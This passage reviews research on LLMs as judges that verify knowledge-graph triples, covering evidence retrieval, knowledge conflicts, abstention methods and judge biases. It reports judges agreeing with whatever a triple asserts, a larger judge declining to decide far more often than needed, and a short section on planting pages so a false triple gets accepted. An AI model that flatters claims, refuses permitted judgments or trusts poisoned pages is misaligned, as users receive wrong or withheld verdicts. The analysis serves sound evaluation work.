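On DBpedia, evidence helped all five models distinguish true triples from false ones, as measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for any judge that guesses. This score ranged from 0.16 to 0.27 without evidence and from 0.24 to 0.34 with it. Gemma2's F1(T) nevertheless fell because the model became stricter, accepting fewer true triples but catching 64% of the errors instead of 46%. Its accuracy also fell, from about 76% to 69%, because most DBpedia triples are true, and the additional true triples it rejected outnumbered the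 additional errors it caught.

Evidence helped every model on DBpedia, but not by much. Even with evidence, the best model rejected a quarter of the true triples and missed about four in ten of the false ones.

### Examples instead of evidence

Shami and colleagues conclude that adding examples to the prompt consistently improves performance. Examples raised F1(T) compared with the direct question in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and test set and lowered it in three.

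The examples did not make Mistral or GPT-4o mini better at telling true triples from false ones. Mistral's F1(T) of 0.89 is the highest on DBpedia, but it accepted about 92% of the true triples and 84% of the false ones. A judge that always answers "true" would score 0.92. With the same examples, GPT-4o mini accepted fewer triples, including only about 22% of the true ones.

Examples did help two models on DBpedia, raising sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.26 to 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.16 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 did almost as well with examples, which require no search, as with evidence (0.24).

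### Comparing the scores with a coin flip

Shami and colleagues compare the methods with random guessing, which they put at about 0.62 for F1(T) and 0.29 for F1(F). These values match a coin flip on all 13,530 triples together, of which 80% are true. They are misleading for a single test set, because the scores of a coin flip depend on μ:

F1(T) = μ / (μ + 0.5)

F1(F) = (1 − μ) / (1.5 − μ)

| Test set | Coin flip, F1(T) | Coin flip, F1(F) |
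|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| YAGO | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| DBpedia | 0.63 | 0.23 |

A DBpedia judge with an F1(F) of 0.36 is therefore further above chance than the overall figure suggests.

Several models score below the coin flip on F1(T), on FactBench and DBpedia mostly because they are too inclined to answer "false". Shami and colleagues interpret the low scores as showing that a poor method can make a judge worse than guessing. With examples, GPT-4o mini's F1(T) over all the triples was only 0.40, but even on DBpedia, where its F1(T) was lowest, it rejected false triples more often than true ones. A user could improve such a judge by correcting its bias, which wouldn't help a judge that was guessing.

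### Why every judge looks hopeless on YAGO

No method scored above 0.03 for F1(F) on YAGO. Shami and colleagues attribute these low scores to a "strong model bias toward positive classifications", but the number of false triples explains much of the result.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, far better than any of these models on DBpedia, would catch about ten of YAGO's eleven false triples. It would also reject about 138 of the 1,375 true ones, so its F1(F) would be only 0.13. (If μ were exactly 0.99, there would be 14 false triples instead of eleven, and the score would be 0.15.) To reach 0.50 while catching ten of the eleven, a judge could wrongly reject at most 19 true triples, which requires a sensitivity of 98.6%.

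The direct-question scores also contradict the idea that the models favour "true". A judge that always answers "true" has an F1(F) of zero, while one that always answers "false" gets about 0.02, the same as most of the models. F1(T) shows how far they leaned. Nearly all YAGO triples are true, so the precision of a "true" label is close to 0.99 whatever the judge does, and the share of true triples it accepted follows from

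sensitivity = precision × F1(T) / (2 × precision − F1(T))

Qwen2.5's F1(T) of 0.42 implies that it accepted about 27% of the true triples and rejected about a thousand. GPT-4o mini accepted about 32% and Mistral 42%, so three of the five models leaned clearly towards "false".

The explanation fits the runs with evidence better. In those runs, the models accepted 81% to 93% of the true triples, and their F1(F) scores imply that each caught only one to three of the eleven errors, far fewer than the 90% judge would have caught. But one or two mistaken labels among the eleven would change this comparison.

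### Why evidence helped so little on DBpedia

The share of false triples accounts for some, but not most, of the difference between DBpedia and FactBench. If Gemma2 had kept its FactBench sensitivity and specificity on DBpedia, its F1(F) would have fallen from 0.89 to about 0.76, but it fell to 0.38.

Excluding Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation either, because Shami and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from the evidence for both sets, and FactBench still showed large gains. The exclusion probably reduces the gains more on DBpedia, where more of the facts are obscure, which is consistent with the judges' lower error rates on common knowledge.

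Their error analysis, which groups the open models' explanations of their own mistakes, suggests a limit to how much missing evidence explains. The totals match the runs with evidence. Added up over the four models, the mistakes divide as follows:

| Group | FactBench | YAGO | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lacks the details or entities | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Relationships between people | 9% | 53% | 1% |
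| Roles, locations and teams | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Places and nationality | 59% | 8% | 59% |
| Genres and classification | 8% | 34% | 15% |
| Identifiers and biography | less than 1% | 1% | 9% |

Most of these groups sort errors by the triple's topic rather than by cause, so mistakes about places may be common only because many of the triples concern places. The first group, missing evidence, is a cause. With evidence, the models got 31% of their DBpedia verdicts and 14% of their FactBench verdicts wrong. Missing evidence accounts for 3.7 points of the DBpedia error rate and 1.1 points of the FactBench rate, so it explains less than three points of the 17-point gap. Its real contribution could be larger, because a model that misread a loosely related page might not have mentioned that the right page was missing.

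Shami and colleagues suggest that the variety of DBpedia's 1,092 predicates makes it harder to find relevant pages. The variety could equally make the triples harder to understand, as with UMLS, and then even a good page wouldn't be enough to judge them. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with their agent. On one set of Freebase triples, 25 of its 128 errors were rejections caused by reading a relation too narrowly or otherwise misjudging its scope.

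The errors in DBpedia are also natural, and the pages may repeat a mistake that DBpedia took from a text. A single search was almost no help with the natural errors in Heo and colleagues' Korean triples either. But repeated mistakes can't explain why the judges rejected so many true DBpedia triples. Even with evidence, their sensitivity was 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 on FactBench.

Obscure facts and unclear predicates would both make true triples harder to confirm, so together they are probably the best explanation. Labels from 2015 may add to the problem, because the pages describe the world after that date. Adding a definition of each predicate to the prompt, while leaving the evidence unchanged, could separate the causes. If accuracy rose, that would mean the search wasn't the main problem.

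### What the extra accuracy costs

The time per verdict rises with each method. These are the ranges over the four open models and three test sets:

| Method | Seconds per triple |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.17–0.37 |
| Template | 0.40–0.70 |
| Template and examples | 0.51–0.89 |
| Evidence, already collected | 1.63–2.87 |

Judging with evidence took about seven to thirteen times as long as asking directly. Gemma2 would take about 55 minutes to judge all 9,344 DBpedia triples with the direct question and 6.6 hours with evidence. Collecting the evidence pages one triple at a time would take another 39 days.

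Shami and colleagues consider examples a good compromise between speed and accuracy, particularly with Gemma2 and Mistral. That seems reasonable on FactBench, where Mistral with examples took 0.65 seconds and did better than with the direct question. On DBpedia, Mistral with examples accepted nearly everything, so it would be useless for finding errors.

### Newer comparisons

Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the newer Qwen3-max. Each test set had 1,000 triples, and the researchers made half of them false by swapping an entity for another of the same type. They gave each model either no evidence or a single batch of it. Evidence raised accuracy for all three models on both Freebase and Wikidata triples.

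Their results for Qwen3-max also show how much a model can gain without any evidence:

| Set-up | Freebase: accuracy | Freebase: sensitivity | Wikidata: accuracy | Wikidata: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 77% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no evidence | 81% | 75% | 81% | 67% |
| Agent with evidence | 87% | 82% | 94% | 89% |

Without reasoning or search, Qwen3-max behaved much like GPT-4o mini on FactBench, rejecting most of the artificial errors but also many true triples. Reasoning alone closed nearly half of the gap between this baseline and the agent that reasons and searches on Freebase, and about a third of it on Wikidata. Comparing a quick verdict with the agent therefore overstates the benefit of search, so a fair test of evidence should let the model reason in both runs.

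When Ma and colleagues removed the step that uses the graph's definitions of entities and relations to plan the investigation, the agent's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on Freebase and 14.6 on Wikidata. Removing Wikipedia and web search lowered accuracy by roughly as much. The large effect of the planning step fits the idea that judges often fail because they don't identify a triple's exact meaning, although the step does more than explain predicates.

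Evidence can also come from the graph itself. Ieng and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the triples most similar in meaning to the one under test. The comparison below uses the better of their two ways of phrasing the triple in each case:

| Graph | F1(T), no context | F1(T), similar triples |
|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| WN18RR | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The gain on WN18RR is notable because Wikidata had not helped GPT-3.5 there. Similar triples show how a graph uses its own relations, which an outside source may not explain. On a fourth graph, which an LLM built from economic and policy documents, the best F1(T) with any prompt was 0.68, about what a judge would get by always answering "true".

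However, the test scores judges on whether they agree with the graph. Ieng and colleagues removed a fifth of each graph's triples and counted a candidate as correct if it was one of them. A true fact that was never in the graph would count as false. If the graph contains a systematic error, similar triples could also lead the judge to accept other triples with the same error.

None of these comparisons includes a leading model from 2026. Such a model stores far more facts than GPT-3.5 did, so evidence will probably add less on well-known facts, as it added little for GPT-4. Evidence should still help with facts newer than the model's training data, but none of these test sets was designed to measure that benefit.

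## How a judge weighs supplied text against its own knowledge

Evidence helps most judges, but it can also lead them to misjudge facts they would have judged correctly without it, as happened with Gemma2 on DBpedia. A model that reads passages still has what it learned in training, and a knowledge conflict arises when the passages contradict that knowledge.

### The four cases

Take the true triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). The retrieved text can be right or wrong about her birthplace, and so can the model. A judge that has to decide what is true should respond as follows:

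| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text right | Give the verdict both support | Follow the text |
| Text wrong | Keep to its own knowledge | Answer "unknown" |

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, built a set of 36,266 multiple-choice questions around these four cases. To create the case where both the model's knowledge and the supplied text are wrong, they took facts newer than the models' training data, such as the A18 chip in the iPhone 16, and changed the supporting text to name an older chip. The correct response in this case is "I don't know".

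When the supplied text agrees with the judge's own knowledge, the judge can't tell whether both are right or both repeat the same mistake. A true-or-false verdict can also hide a disagreement between them. If the claim is that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but the text gives Vienna and the model's own knowledge gives Paris, both lead to a verdict of "false". The judge would notice the disagreement only by comparing the cities.

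### Two instructions, two correct answers

The table doesn't apply if the prompt asks for an entailment label. The model should then ignore its own knowledge in all four cases, so overriding a wrong page is a mistake, even though it is correct when the table applies.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how well models follow each instruction. To establish a model's own answer, they asked the same question in several wordings and kept only consistent answers. They then gave the model passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly.

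When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd passage and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it. When it was told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones. Each source thus influenced the model's answers even when it was told to use only the other. Changing the strength of the instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

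The 33.7% figure probably overstates the danger from false pages, because the plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer. A model that followed those passages disobeyed the instruction but didn't necessarily accept a false claim.

### Following text that is wrong

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on claims from fact-checking sites. Seven models first judged each claim without evidence. A model that was wrong then saw the real evidence, while a model that was right saw a false version, which GPT-4o had made by swapping names in the real evidence or reversing its meaning.

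| Model | Right without evidence | Correct verdicts kept beside false evidence | Wrong verdicts corrected by real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 61% | 31% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 62% | 27% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the shares of right and wrong verdicts before and after the evidence. Mistral's 15% is far below guessing on a two-way choice, so something other than missing knowledge must have affected it.)

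Qwen3-32B was by far the most accurate without evidence, but it lost half of its correct verdicts when given false evidence. GPT-4o mini lost 60% of its correct verdicts to false evidence and corrected only 27% of its wrong ones when given real evidence. The two percentages cover different claims, and the claims a model gets wrong are likely to be harder. Real evidence may also be less direct than a passage written to contradict a claim. Size seems to help, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 handled both false and real evidence much better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

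A second test used 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had wrongly rejected. Given the right evidence, Llama 3 accepted 97% of them and Phi-4 only 25%. A judge like Phi-4 might keep rejecting the claim about Roku's new headquarters even with the correct page in its prompt. But a model that accepts any claim with a page attached would score 100%, so Llama 3's score doesn't prove that it read the evidence carefully.

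Outdated pages are a special case because they were once right. A page that places Roku in Los Gatos, where the company used to be based, has nothing visibly wrong with it. Gader and Algergawy include the date of each passage, which at least lets the judge prefer more recent passages.

A judge should leave its verdict open when the supplied text is off-topic, but text of any kind seems to make models more likely to answer. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain the right one.

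Fact-checking prompts can reduce the problem. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 claims with only passages written for other claims, and let them answer "not enough information". A model with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion decided 21. Between 63% and 81% of such verdicts matched the human label, so the judges were probably drawing on memory in many cases. In their prompt for LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski tell the judge to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something, and they include three worked examples.

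### Overriding text that is right

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite mistake in a task where the supplied text is right by definition. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate matches the reference. The researchers replaced the reference with a different answer, which was a random one of the same type or a plausible one written by GPT-5. They kept only replacements that contradicted the judges' own knowledge.

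For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book. The original reference answer is Shere Khan, and the replacement is Bing Russell. Each reference is paired with two candidate answers, Shere Khan and Bing Russell, which gives four combinations. The judge should mark a candidate correct only when it matches the reference.

Thirteen judges did this for questions from four datasets. The table shows how accurate five of these judges were with random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity.

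| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | PopQA, original | PopQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B with thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

GPT-4o failed mostly by rejecting candidates that matched the reference. When the reference answer on SciQ was replaced, it correctly rejected 85.5% of the candidates that didn't match the replacement but accepted only 14.0% of those that did.

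Three further results suggest that the judge's memory causes the drop. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements, though it lowered the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had appealed to its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate incorrect even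 though it matched the reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. This holds within the Llama and Qwen families they tested, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The problem may be largely gone in the newest models for this simple matching task, though GPT-5.2's 31-point gap in the tests by Sun, Bai and Dredze suggests that it persists when the task requires more than comparing names.

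Lee and colleagues didn't test fact verification, but their results should carry over fairly directly to prompts that ask for an entailment label based on a retrieved passage. A judge of triples has no reference answer to override, and the passage is the closest equivalent. The judge might mark a triple "contradicted" even though the passage plainly supports it, and an instruction to use only the passages wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

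Overriding supplied text is partly useful in a judge that has to decide what is true. Such a judge should reject a page that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, for example. The tendency to override is also strongest for famous, stable facts, which the model is most likely to get right. The risk is greatest when a fact that rarely changes has just changed, because the model's belief is then firm but out of date.

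A judge can also give the same verdict after its evidence is removed. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had judges cite the sentences behind each verdict, deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. On FEVER, Llama 3.1 kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o mini kept 45% and 22%. The remaining sentences sometimes still supported the claim, which explains part of the accuracy kept after the first deletion but less of that kept after the fourth.

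Ordinary training on claims and evidence raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 83.1% to 96.2% but made it even less dependent on the evidence. It kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues then trained it on each claim both with and without the evidence, with "not enough information" as the right answer when the evidence was missing. Accuracy was about the same, at 95.7%, but the model kept only 1% of it after that deletion. Such a judge is well suited to entailment labels. A judge of truth can reasonably keep a correct verdict that its own knowledge supports, but its citation then doesn't show why it reached that verdict.

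### Long prompts and buried evidence

Even without a conflict, correct evidence helps only if the judge uses it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on claims from three datasets, giving them each claim first alone and then with the correct evidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy, claim alone | Accuracy, with evidence | Gain |
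|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.01–0.10 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.14–0.20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.01–0.08 |

The high scores for ClimateFEVER claims without evidence are less impressive than they look, because a model could score 0.72 by always giving the most common label. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of the claims have that label. HOVER's gains were probably small because its claims require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. A failed search can't be the cause, since the models had the right sentences. A typical triple states a single fact, so FEVEROUS may be a better guide than HOVER to how models judge triples.

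The researchers then hid the evidence in an unrelated text, the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and placed the evidence at eleven positions from start to end. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens. Accuracy was usually highest when the evidence was at the start or end of the prompt.

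On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.62 with no evidence and 0.52 with evidence in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt, so the prompt's length more than offset the benefit of the evidence. Qwen3-32B was the most stable model. On average, it scored higher with evidence than without, wherever the evidence appeared in the prompt.

A pipeline that supplies many passages should therefore put the most relevant ones first or last and leave out weak ones. Real search results could distract a judge more than the llama article did, because they are often about the same entity as the triple.

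### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Searching only when the model is unsure is one way to avoid both the cost of a search and the risk of a bad page. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this approach in its survey of earlier methods. FLARE searches when the model is about to write a sentence it has low confidence in. Adaptive-RAG chooses no search, one search or several for each question. In tests, several searches gave the best accuracy but took several times as long. FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again after each step, and forcing it to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy.

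All of these depend on the model being unsure when it is wrong, and the confidence measures described earlier capture this only in part. Sun, Shang and colleagues called a model confident if it gave the same verdict every time they asked. DeepSeek-V3 was confident in 90% of its wrong verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 48%. Searching only when the verdicts varied would have left those errors unchecked. The researchers sampled with little randomness, which makes a model look more consistent, and a finer measure of confidence might catch more errors.

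### Testing whether the passages are enough

Another approach is to search first and then check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to judge the fact. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. This definition needs no reference answer, so it can be used for triples. For the same reason, the test detects missing evidence but not false evidence, and a page wrongly placing Curie's birth in Vienna counts as sufficient.

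Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, correctly labelled whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would still be too strict, because leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and let it answer only above a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%, though it made no difference for one model and dataset.

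Checking whether the supplied text is sufficient helps less when the judge already has the evidence it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. One version of the system checked whether the passages were enough and, if not, searched for the missing fact. On a small collection where the evidence was easy to find, this and other adaptive methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain.

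With the single search, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims "not enough information", although the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but the system's safeguards overturned it. In one case, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim but wrote "supported" in the verdict field, so the software changed the answer to "not enough information". When the researchers switched to full collections of pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the adaptive methods recovered the loss.

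Larger models can be too cautious as well. In the study with 300 claims, when given the correct evidence, the 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 and the 27-billion-parameter judge on only 156, because the larger model declined to decide far more often.

### Choosing between text and memory

Sun, Shang and colleagues propose choosing the source that gives steadier answers. The model judges a claim five times with the evidence and five times without it, and each time they read its probability p for "true". For each set of five, they compute

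D = H(average p) − average of H(p)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. D is zero if all five probabilities are the same and grows as they spread out. The method uses the model's own verdict if D is clearly lower without the evidence than with it, and otherwise follows the evidence.

When correct and false evidence were equally common, its accuracy was between 57% and 63% across six models. It beat the best alternative by 6.6 points on Mistral-7B and by 0.1 on GPT-4o mini, but was less accurate than the best alternative on Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing gives 50%, so none of these methods chose well. A model can also be consistently wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 often was.

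BRIDGE, the method of Dai and colleagues, also considers what kind of question it is dealing with. It works in four steps:

1. A model estimates how far the question depends on retrieved text (r) and on the model's own knowledge (g), with r + g = 1. A question about a recent phone should get a high r.
2. BRIDGE splits the question into smaller ones and divides them between a search engine and the model in these proportions.
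3. A scoring model measures how well the new search results match the supplied text (s) and how well the model's new answers match its stated knowledge (m), each from 0 to 1. It also compares the text with the model's knowledge. If they largely agree, BRIDGE uses both.
4. Otherwise it calculates a trust score for each source:

trust in the text = r × (s + 1 − m)

trust in the model = g × (m + 1 − s)

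If the model has the higher trust score, BRIDGE relies on the model when that score is above 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer. If the text has the higher score, BRIDGE relies on the text when that score is at least 1.1, declines to answer when it is below 0.5, and otherwise rewrites the smaller questions and tries again, up to three times. For example, with r = 0.8, s = 0.9 and m = 0.4, trust in the text is 1.2 and trust in the model is 0.1, so BRIDGE relies on the text.

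On the researchers' own questions, the version of BRIDGE with a specially trained first step scored 77.9% with GPT-3.5 and 85.5% with Qwen 72B. The best competing method scored 66.4% with both models. BRIDGE used about six model calls per question. Questions where both sources were wrong remained the hardest, with a score of 50.8% using GPT-3.5. Without the scoring rules in step 4, GPT-3.5 correctly declined to answer only 7.9% of those questions.

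However, the test may favour BRIDGE. The questions on which the model's knowledge was out of date all concerned recent or changing facts, while the others came from an older collection. A first step trained on such data could learn to pick the source by recognising the type of question. The prompt also included the "model's knowledge" as text, whereas a real judge's memory is not written out so clearly.

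Results on two other datasets are a better check. These are the shares of exactly correct answers with GPT-3.5:

| Method | Deliberately corrupted text | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 44.4% | 72.5% |
| OPIN, which favours the text | 23.5% | 76.3% |
| USC, which favours the model's most consistent answer | 70.7% | 26.3% |
| BRIDGE, trained | 72.2% | 78.5% |

BRIDGE is only slightly better than the best alternative in each column, but OPIN and USC each fail badly in one column. A fixed preference for text or memory is therefore a poor choice for a graph with both old and new facts. BRIDGE hasn't been tried on triples with human labels, where the predicate could help with the first step by showing whether the fact can change.

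### Sources that disagree and planted pages

Retrieved pages can contradict each other as well as the model's own knowledge. Whether two different answers conflict depends on the predicate. Two pages can both be right if they name different prizes won by the same person, or if they give a company's headquarters in different years.

Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models two contradictory passages and expected them to report both answers. When both passages were plausible, scores ranged from 41 to 61 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 59.7. In related tests that repeated a passage several times, the models' remaining mistakes tended towards the answer that appeared most often.

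Agreement between web pages is weaker evidence when the pages copy from each other. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of giving a particular false birthplace. The chance that three independent pages all give it is 0.1%, but if two of them copied the third, the chance is still 10%. A pipeline should therefore count independent sources instead of pages, although reworded copies are hard to detect.

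Someone who wants a false triple accepted can exploit the same weakness by publishing the claim on several sites. A search that ranks pages by their similarity to the triple could favour these pages, because they state the claim directly. Searching with a neutral question, as AutoVU-KG does, gives genuine pages a better chance of being retrieved. If the model's confident answer from its own knowledge contradicts every page, a person should check the triple. Both measures protect well-known facts best. For an obscure entity, there may be no genuine page to outweigh the planted ones, and the model may have no knowledge that contradicts them.

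## Judge biases, and what voting among models corrects

In most research on LLM judges, the judge reads two long answers to a question and picks the better one, which is a different job from checking triples. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The same work documented three biases, which *FinTradeBench* (2026) lists as position, verbosity and self-enhancement. A judge may prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, because it is long, or because the judge wrote it. Only self-enhancement is a serious problem for a judge that reads one triple and answers "true" or "false".

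### Order and length

Order bias can occur only when a judge sees at least two answers together. To control for it, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, show the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a tie if the choice changes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoids the problem by putting each answer in its own prompt, which is the usual setup for judging triples. Statements of five or six words also vary too little in length for length bias to matter much. A judging prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) warns the model against being swayed by the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but these warnings would not help it judge a single triple such as (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw).

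Even when a model judges one triple at a time, the order of other items in the prompt can affect its verdict. These items may include two lettered options, examples or several passages, and models use passages in the middle of a long prompt less well. Putting 50 triples into one prompt to save money would also make the order of the triples a possible source of bias.

### Accepting whatever the triple asserts

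Because a triple is stated as fact, a judge that has learned to agree with its user may accept it even when it is false. Llama-2-70B was the extreme case, accepting nearly every triple. Llama 3.1 still accepted 57% of the false triples in both NELL and DBpedia when Marchesin and colleagues tested it without documents. Judges can now also err toward rejection, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it rejected many true triples.

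An easy way to test a judge for bias is to change the object of a fact and ask again. A judge that accepts both Warsaw and Vienna as Marie Curie's birthplace is accepting whatever the prompt states, and one that rejects both is probably rejecting whatever it doesn't recognise. This test works only for predicates with a single correct object.

### Sensitivity to wording

If a model is unsure about a triple, a small change in the prompt can change its verdict, though the size of the effect depends on what changes. Krumdick and colleagues reran part of their study with reworded instructions and found no meaningful variation. In FactCheck, Shami and colleagues compared prompts that differed in structure as well as wording. All four open models correctly judged roughly 4,600 triples with the direct question, about 3,200 with the structured template, and more than 5,200 once the template included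 examples.

Judges can also be insensitive to changes that do matter, according to research reviewed in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). For triples, the danger would be one that is nearly correct, such as a triple with a birth year off by one.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

A judge can easily reject a false triple for the wrong reason. It might reject (Marie Curie, birthplace, Vienna) because it associates Curie with Paris, and a true-or-false label would not show this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* therefore scores judges by the reasons they give. Its task is different, but the same problem probably inflates specificity on sets like FactBench, where a judge can catch an altered triple with only a vague sense that something is wrong.

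The stated reason may also have played no part in the verdict, especially if the model writes the verdict first. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a deliberately wrong reference answer, the judges still marked some responses correct. Most of these verdicts were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the response agreed with the reference when it didn't. In other cases, the judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. For triples, the hand check by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, since 15 in 100 correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence.

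### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues asked how well an LLM can judge an answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from the benchmark MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the three markers reached no clear verdict.

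Five of the models then judged the responses one at a time as correct or incorrect. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
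| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human reference raised κ sharply on the same questions, so a lopsided mix of right and wrong responses can't be the main reason κ was low without one. It may have contributed, because those questions were probably harder for every model, so most responses to them may have been wrong, and κ tends to be lower when one label dominates. The samples are small, and GPT-4o's κ was 0.16 ± 0.14.

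Letting the judge write its own reference answer first didn't solve the problem. With its own reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.13 on the questions it couldn't answer. When it chose between a correct and an incorrect response, its own reference lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent, which can mislead anyone who uses them.

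The results fit the simple model of a judge that recognises some triples and guesses the rest. The problem is probably less severe for triples than these results suggest, though, because many of the finance questions require a calculation, and a judge that can't do it can't recognise the right answer.

A judge of triples has no reference answer, but it can have documents. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 test pairs. Supplying the relevant knowledge raised this to 0.852, and supplying the reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it. Good documents may therefore provide most of the benefit of a reference, if the search finds them. The study also found that a reference does harm when it is only one of several acceptable outputs. A judge of triples could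 similarly reject a correct triple that names one of an actor's notable films because a page names another.

### A model that judges its own triples

LLMs now write triples as well as judge them, as GPT-5.1 did for GPTKB 2.0. A model that judges its own triples can approve errors that come from its own false beliefs. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Marie Curie was born in Vienna would write the triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Vienna) and then judge it true.

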